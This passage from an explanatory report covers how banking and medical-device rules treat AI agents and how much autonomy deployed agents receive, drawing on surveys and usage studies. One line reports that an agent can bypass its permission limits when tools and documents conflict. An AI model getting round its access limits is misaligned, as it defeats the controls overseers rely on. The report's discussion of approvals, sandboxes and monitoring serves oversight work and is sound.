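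Outcomes analysis would work for an open agent loop, since a bank can compare approvals with later frauds without knowing how the agent reached each one. Conceptual soundness would be harder to assess, because the validator has no written method to examine and the bank may know little about the language model's training data. Banks already face part of this problem with conventional models from outside suppliers, whose code and data they often can't inspect. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to understand the design of these models and monitor their results.

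### Two exclusions with different reasons

The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2026 definition adds the word "complex" and drops "mathematical". It also excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

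The exclusion of rules follows from the definition. A rule that escalates every dissolved company makes no estimate that could be compared with an outcome. According to IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management*, the OCC's 2021 handbook similarly distinguished uncertain estimates from results that deterministic rules define. But in the handbook, the OCC also expected banks to match their controls to a tool's risk and complexity, whether or not the tool counted as a model. The OCC rescinded the handbook in April 2026.

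A rule can cause harm even if it doesn't meet the new definition of a model. Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic, so a similar calculation at a bank would probably fall outside that definition.

The only reason the agencies gave for excluding generative and agentic AI is that it is novel. They did not say that these systems estimate nothing, carry little risk or cannot be validated, and the footnote even refers to them as "models". The agencies also announced at the same time that they planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, so the exclusion looks more like a postponement.

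Neither exclusion exempts a system from controls, because under the footnote a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. American Banker criticised the agencies for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about agentic AI themselves.

The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound banking, as KPMG (2026) also notes. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

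### The business-customer check under both versions

The two versions would classify the parts of the check as follows. Some classifications are debatable because neither version discusses a system like this one.

| Part of the check | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that escalate dissolved companies or mismatched names | Usually not models, because they estimate nothing | Not models |
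| Risk score fitted to past frauds | A model | A model, if it is complex enough |
| Risk score with points chosen by a compliance officer | Arguably a model, because expert judgement could be an input | Probably not a model |
| Language model that reads the owners' names | Unclear, because a name is not a quantitative estimate | Outside the guidance as generative AI |
| Open agent loop | Unclear, because a verdict is not a quantitative estimate either | Outside the guidance as agentic AI |

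The risk score is the only part of the fixed workflow that clearly remains under the 2026 guidance. The score uses the owners' names that the language model extracted. If the bank validates only the score, it may miss errors elsewhere that affect it, and even a thoroughly validated score can be wrong if the model extracted the wrong names.

The agent loop can call the same risk score as a tool. The score is still a model, but now the agent chooses when to use it and what to enter. The agent might score a charity with a formula built for companies. The Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, so the bank would need to give the tool a precondition that rejects charities.

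The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to combat money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The anti-money-laundering laws still apply to the bank, whichever design it chooses.

### What supervisors ask about agents

In April, the agencies said they would issue the request for information on AI "in the near future", but they appear not to have done so by the end of November 2026. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* in June and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) in July both described the request as planned. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns the FDIC's own technology examinations, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports.

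CNA, citing unnamed sources, reported that examiners were asking individual banks how they use AI in higher-risk work, including customer checks and sanctions screening. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported that by October the questions covered limits on agents, approval of agents' actions and whether banks could audit agents' decisions.

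On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners, which it announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for what most people call AI. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, so it addresses much of what the April guidance left out. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

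A bank might begin by documenting, in testable terms, what an agent may do. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes a passage under which activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". If the bank's document permits approvals only after a sanctions screening, an agent that approves a company without one would have failed, even if the company is honest.

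The framework also recognises that ordinary validation may not be enough when outputs vary, systems change often or an outside company supplies the model, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) likewise reports that one-time validation may be insufficient. An AI system can take harmful actions while running normally, so a bank needs more than crash alarms. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions.

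The OCC's four illustrative tiers depend on factors such as consequences, autonomy and human oversight, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The OCC does not rank systems by whether their steps are fixed. A simple rules-based agent that can make payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Both designs of the business-customer check can approve an account without a person, so the bank couldn't place the workflow in a low tier just because its code is predictable.

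In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that expressly include generative AI and AI agents. Under the proposal, financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each use matters, and scale their controls accordingly. The proposal treats agents as one more kind of AI to manage, whereas the three American agencies put off addressing them.

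### The software life cycle for medical devices

Medical device makers face stricter control than banks. In the United States, most moderate-risk and high-risk devices need FDA authorisation before sale, and a significant change can require a new submission.

IEC 62304 is the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software. It appeared in 2006 and was amended in 2015. The FDA recognises it, so a manufacturer can use conformity with it as part of its evidence. The standard prescribes activities and records but leaves the choice of programming method to the manufacturer.

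Suppose a company makes software that reads chest X-rays and moves suspected collapsed lungs to the top of a radiologist's queue. Under IEC 62304, it would work roughly as follows:

1. It writes requirements that someone can test, such as "No X-ray leaves the queue until a radiologist has read it."
2. It divides the software into parts, such as an image receiver, a classifier and a queue manager, and defines how they exchange data.
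3. It designs and writes each part, tests the parts separately and together, and then tests the whole system against the requirements.
4. It releases an identified version and documents any known faults that remain.
5. It investigates later problems, assesses each proposed change and repeats the affected tests.

The amount of work depends on how badly a software failure could hurt someone. Software is in class A if it cannot cause injury, class B if it could cause minor injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. The classification also considers safeguards outside the software. A collapsed lung can kill if nobody reads the X-ray in time, so this software could be in class C unless another safeguard ensures a prompt reading.

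The standard also covers "software of unknown provenance", which is software that the manufacturer did not develop for a medical device or for which it lacks adequate development records. For classes B and C, the manufacturer has to state what it needs such a component to do and how well. A language model from an outside provider would normally fall into this category. The manufacturer can specify that the model must return one of three labels, but it can't inspect how the provider developed the model.

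### Changes approved in advance

Retraining a machine-learning device on new data may improve it, but a separate FDA review of every retrained version would be slow. Congress therefore gave the agency explicit authority in 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers submit with their devices. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

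The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 divides a change control plan into three parts. The description of modifications identifies each change specifically enough for someone to verify it. The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining method, tests, acceptance criteria and update procedure. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination.

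| Possible change to the X-ray software | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Retrain the classifier on more X-rays, with the same inputs and purpose | The plan can describe it and set minimum performance |
| Accept images from another manufacturer's X-ray machine | The plan can describe it, with tests on images from that machine |
| Release a retrained version that misses the acceptance criteria | The plan does not permit it |
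| Diagnose pneumonia and recommend treatment | The new intended use needs new review |

The tests must prevent the company from trying versions until one happens to pass. Suppose that each unfit version has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others. If the company tests ten unfit versions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A protocol can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or requiring a final test on images that the developers have never used.

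### Specifying a device that chooses its own steps

An agent version of the X-ray software might choose which earlier images and patient records to open before it ranks a new X-ray. If it opens three records for one patient and none for another, the device has not changed. A predetermined change control plan covers only changes between versions, so the company has to address this variation in the original specification and tests.

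The company could specify much of the agent's behavior, because IEC 62304 does not require a list of every path. It could name the permitted tools, limit the number of calls and have the queue manager block the removal of any unread X-ray. It could also set a maximum share of collapsed lungs that the agent may rank too low. The rule on unread X-rays would hold whatever the agent does, but the company would need repeated tests on cases with known diagnoses to support a claim that the agent stays within the error limit.

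The standard requires a detailed design for each software unit in class C. The company can write one for the loop, the tools and the checks around them, but not for how the model will decide whether an earlier image matters. It can document the model as software of unknown provenance, but that doesn't explain the model's decisions, so the evidence has to come from tests and external safeguards.

Later changes to the agent are harder to approve in advance. A plan to "use the provider's next model" doesn't specify what will be different. A narrower plan could name the replacement model, keep the tools, inputs and intended use the same, and repeat the tests of both the results and the steps the agent takes to reach them. The FDA might still want a new submission if the replacement behaves very differently. A new tool is easier to describe than a new model, but it could let the agent do things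 that the original review didn't cover. If the agent could write its own tools during use, the company couldn't list them beforehand.

### Generative devices

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled device software. It covers these devices in general and doesn't prescribe a fixed order of steps. The agency has discussed generative devices mostly through its Digital Health Advisory Committee. For the committee's November 2024 meeting, the FDA prepared a paper on problems such as variable output, invented content and foundation models (large general-purpose models) whose details a device maker may not know.

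In October 2023, the FDA stated that no device it had authorised used generative AI or a large language model. It later said it would look for ways to label devices with foundation models in its public list. When the committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative devices for mental health, the agency had authorised none for that purpose.

Prof. Valmed, a German decision-support tool that uses a language model, received a CE mark as a medical device in 2025. It answers health professionals' questions from a curated collection of medical documents and leaves treatment decisions to them. The mark is evidence that a language model can be part of a certified device, at least when the device's function is this narrow.

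### Written requirements and cautious design

None of these American documents requires the order of steps to be fixed in code. The 2026 bank guidance does not cover agents, the OCC's framework describes controls that a bank "may" use, and the FDA's change control plans concern changes to a device. IEC 62304 requires records and tests that are easier to produce for a fixed workflow, but it does not ban agents. The draft European rules for drug manufacturing would go much further by excluding language models from critical uses.

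Firms and their advisers often choose narrower designs than the rules demand. Mayer Brown, for example, suggests a contract that lets a customer-service agent answer account enquiries and schedule appointments but not waive fees or issue refunds. The law firm says this advice reflects its own views, not OCC requirements. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) likewise notes that departing from the framework is not by itself grounds for a formal supervisory finding, although a failed anti-money-laundering check may break the law.

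A legal definition can also encourage cautious design without requiring it. Since 2016, US law has not counted some software that advises health professionals as a medical device, provided the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exclusion, so the X-ray company could not use it to avoid FDA review. A company that sells text-based advice could avoid review this way, so it has a commercial reason to show its sources and leave each decision to a doctor, even if it believes its agent could safely do more.

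## How much autonomy deployed agents are given

Few companies publish how their agents work, so researchers have to ask the people who build them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the teams had an agent in full production and the other six had one in a final pilot. Among the survey responses, 86 were about systems in production or pilot use. All 47 survey questions were optional and many respondents skipped some, so the number of answers varies by question.

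| Finding about deployed or pilot systems | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Developers set the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The system runs at most ten steps before a user must act | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| It runs at most four steps | 47% | 60 survey responses |
| People check the quality of the output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| A language model checks the quality of the output | 52% | 31 survey responses |
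| Top priority is core technical performance | 38% | 29 survey responses |
| Top priority is compliance and user trust | 17% | 29 survey responses |
| Top priority is transparency and governance | 3% | 29 survey responses |

The abstract of Pan and colleagues' paper correctly gives a step count of "at most 10". The main text says fewer than ten and fewer than five, but the survey's answer options were "Ten or fewer" and "Four or fewer". The paper also says that 74% of systems depend primarily on human evaluation. The survey asked respondents to tick every checking method they used, so 74% is the share that used human checks, whether or not they relied on them most.

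The step count also doesn't show whether the model chooses the steps. The payments firm's agent loop would belong to the 68% because it escalates after ten calls, even though the model chooses each call. A fixed workflow that runs 20 steps without interruption would fall outside that group. Some agents may also stop early only because their tasks are short.

The interviews are better evidence about fixed sequences. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers defined the sequence of tasks beforehand and limited what the agent could do. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent updates programs to run on a newer version of Spark, a system for processing large data sets. It works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't affect live systems, and automated checks test its changes.

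### Autonomy inside a fixed sequence

One of the interviewed teams automates the work that clinicians do to get an insurer's approval for a treatment. Its system looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and finally identifies risks. An agent completes each task on its own, but the tasks and their order are fixed.

In this design, the agent's path can vary only within each task. During the necessity review, for example, the agent might open two old scans for one patient and a specialist's letter for another. Nobody could have listed those choices beforehand, but an auditor still knows that a necessity review followed every coverage lookup. Testers can also run the review on its own, as with the payments firm's reading step.

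The payments firm could copy this design by giving an agent only the document-reading step. The agent might then find the contract that puts an outsider in control of the company. The firm would have to let the agent return a warning as well as a list of owners, and add a rule that escalates every warning.

The insurance team also has a second model score its confidence in each response. Experts review the responses with low scores and a random sample of the others.

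### Access limits and approval points

Six of the interviewed teams restrict their agents to read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in a company's computer systems, writes a bug report and proposes a repair, which engineers carry out. Three teams keep their agents in sandboxes or simulations. Another team has built simplified versions of its live tools, called wrapper interfaces, and lets its agent call only those.

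One team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but reports that an agent can bypass these limits when tools and documents have conflicting permissions. Agents that serve outside customers are often restricted more tightly, such as by searching only chosen document stores, following a fixed sequence of actions and waiting for a person's approval at critical steps.

These measures are everyday versions of the permissions and monitors described earlier, and each protects against only some risks. For example, an agent with read-only access can't damage a live system, but it can still give an engineer a wrong diagnosis.

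Approval can come before an action, after it, or only when a warning sign appears, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 commercial systems that pause for approval, and most ask for approval of one command or call at a time. Devin, a programming agent, instead asks the user to approve a plan and later the finished code. A person who approves a plan makes fewer decisions but has to trust the agent to follow it.

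*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agent products, six of which were business platforms whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes and then finish the task without human involvement. One of the six, n8n, is a tool for building workflows, so a system that runs without a person is not necessarily an open agent loop. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses an email reply to illustrate the difference between two n8n designs, one that saves the model's text as a draft for a person to decide whether to send, and one that sends it without that decision. A fixed workflow that sends its own replies has less human oversight than an open agent loop that can only write drafts.

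### Why teams limit their agents

The interviewed teams mostly gave reliability as their reason for limiting autonomy. They set step limits because problems are complex, the agent's plans vary between runs, and long runs are slow. Many also built the agent to follow an existing business process. Some keep an old model running beside a new one because an upgrade can break a system they had adjusted to the old model's behaviour.

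The survey rankings seem to support this explanation over one based on regulation. Of the 29 people who ranked their priorities, 11 put core technical performance first, 5 put compliance and user trust first, and 1 put transparency and governance first. Of the 69 deployed systems with a stated field, 44% were at least partly in finance and banking, so a lack of regulated firms in the survey does not fully explain the low rankings for compliance.

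The rankings are still weak evidence about motives. Respondents ranked what mattered most for development and deployment, not their reasons for limiting an agent. "Core technical performance" includes speed and computing costs as well as reliability. Testing and tracking versions for audits fall under another category, so the 3% for governance understates interest in assurance. Most respondents were engineers, and a bank's compliance department might have answered differently. In the interviews, several teams said that existing security and compliance requirements had limited what their agents could do.

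Regulation matters more directly in *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a study based on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. One company had to meet safety regulations and had built an experimental group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. It could not adopt them for safety-related work, because it had to document the limits of their behaviour and their output varied too much. One participant said, "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool". Regulation and the concern about reliability are hard to separate here, since the company could not produce the evidence the rules required while the agents' output was so variable.

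Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, offer a simpler reason, which is that the models were not good enough. In December 2025, they gave agents 150 customer-service tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts, with no limit on tool calls, and the best model failed about 40%. Many of the failures would have happened under any step limit. GPT-5, for example, did not recognise a customer's request for a refund on a delivered package as a return.

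The same tests showed the value of letting a model change its plan. Several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled the name without a space, and reported that the shop didn't stock it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches instead. Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the simulation. The models they tested are now about a year old.

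### Who answered the survey

Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through professional contacts and later ones through technical events. They advertised the survey at Berkeley events, in an online course and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The two samples differ in that 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own agent software, while 61% of the survey respondents who answered that question used an outside framework. The researchers present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

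A study of deployed systems also leaves out the projects that failed. Limits may have helped the deployed systems succeed, but some teams with equally strict limits may have failed, and the survey results for deployed systems can't show how many. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, more of the agents could run for tens of steps or without any limit. They interpret this as teams reducing autonomy before deployment. But they surveyed each system only once, so it is also possible that short tasks are easier to launch and that more ambitious agents are deployed later or never.

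### Longer runs and fewer approvals in coding

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent. In each turn, a user types a request and the agent works until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September, but that figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Because the increase continued smoothly through the release of new models, Anthropic concludes that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. However, the number of users was growing quickly, and a change in who used the product could also affect the trend.

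Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user turns this off. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of checking every action beforehand.

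The average run is still short. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each request led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. *TraceLab* (2026) recorded averages of 8 steps and 11 tool calls per request for Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. These averages are close to the ten-step limit in Pan and colleagues' survey, but that limit is the most steps a system *can* run. An agent that averages ten actions and occasionally takes 100 would not count among the 68%.

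In the same sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The insurance team's developers and agents divide the work similarly, but the developers set the tasks once for all cases, while a programmer using Claude can set a new one with each request.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. This evidence does not come from an AI company, although about 69% of it comes from Claude Code. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted almost an hour. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in a further 45.7%. Much of their oversight therefore came after the agent had finished a piece of work. *SWE-chat* also found that agents rarely stopped to ask for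 clarification, while Anthropic reported that Claude Code asked questions more often than users interrupted it. Both findings can be true if interruptions are rare.

### Why code is a special case

Reviewing work afterwards suits programming because a developer can run the code, compare it with the previous version and throw it away. In Baumann and colleagues' data, only 59% of the code that agents wrote made it into the version users saved. A payments firm can't so easily undo the opening of an account once the customer has moved money through it.

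Many programming mistakes also show up quickly. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects some errors within seconds, and automated tests find others. The insurance team in Pan and colleagues' study may learn of a mistake only when somebody loses money or a patient waits too long for approval. This difference probably helps explain why the only interviewed team with an unconstrained agent works on code. Anthropic warns that people may be slower to trust agents in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take considerable effort.

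Data on a wider range of work are less reliable. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls that other companies' software made through its models, almost half of them for software engineering. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably below 73%. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

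Even in software development, companies may allow less autonomy than individual programmers do. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied 12 companies. At seven of them, the most advanced tools in regular use were assistants. Four used agents for limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one used several agents under human direction. No company had an agent that built complete software from a general request. The researchers recruited through professional networks and sought people familiar with AI, so the average company may well be more cautious.

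Participants at these companies valued automated tests but still relied on people to judge whether the code did what they had intended. Tests can also miss security flaws. Baumann and colleagues used a program to scan code for known weaknesses. Code written almost entirely by an agent had about 3.8 times as many new weaknesses per saved line as code people had written themselves. The share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the study's most recent months.
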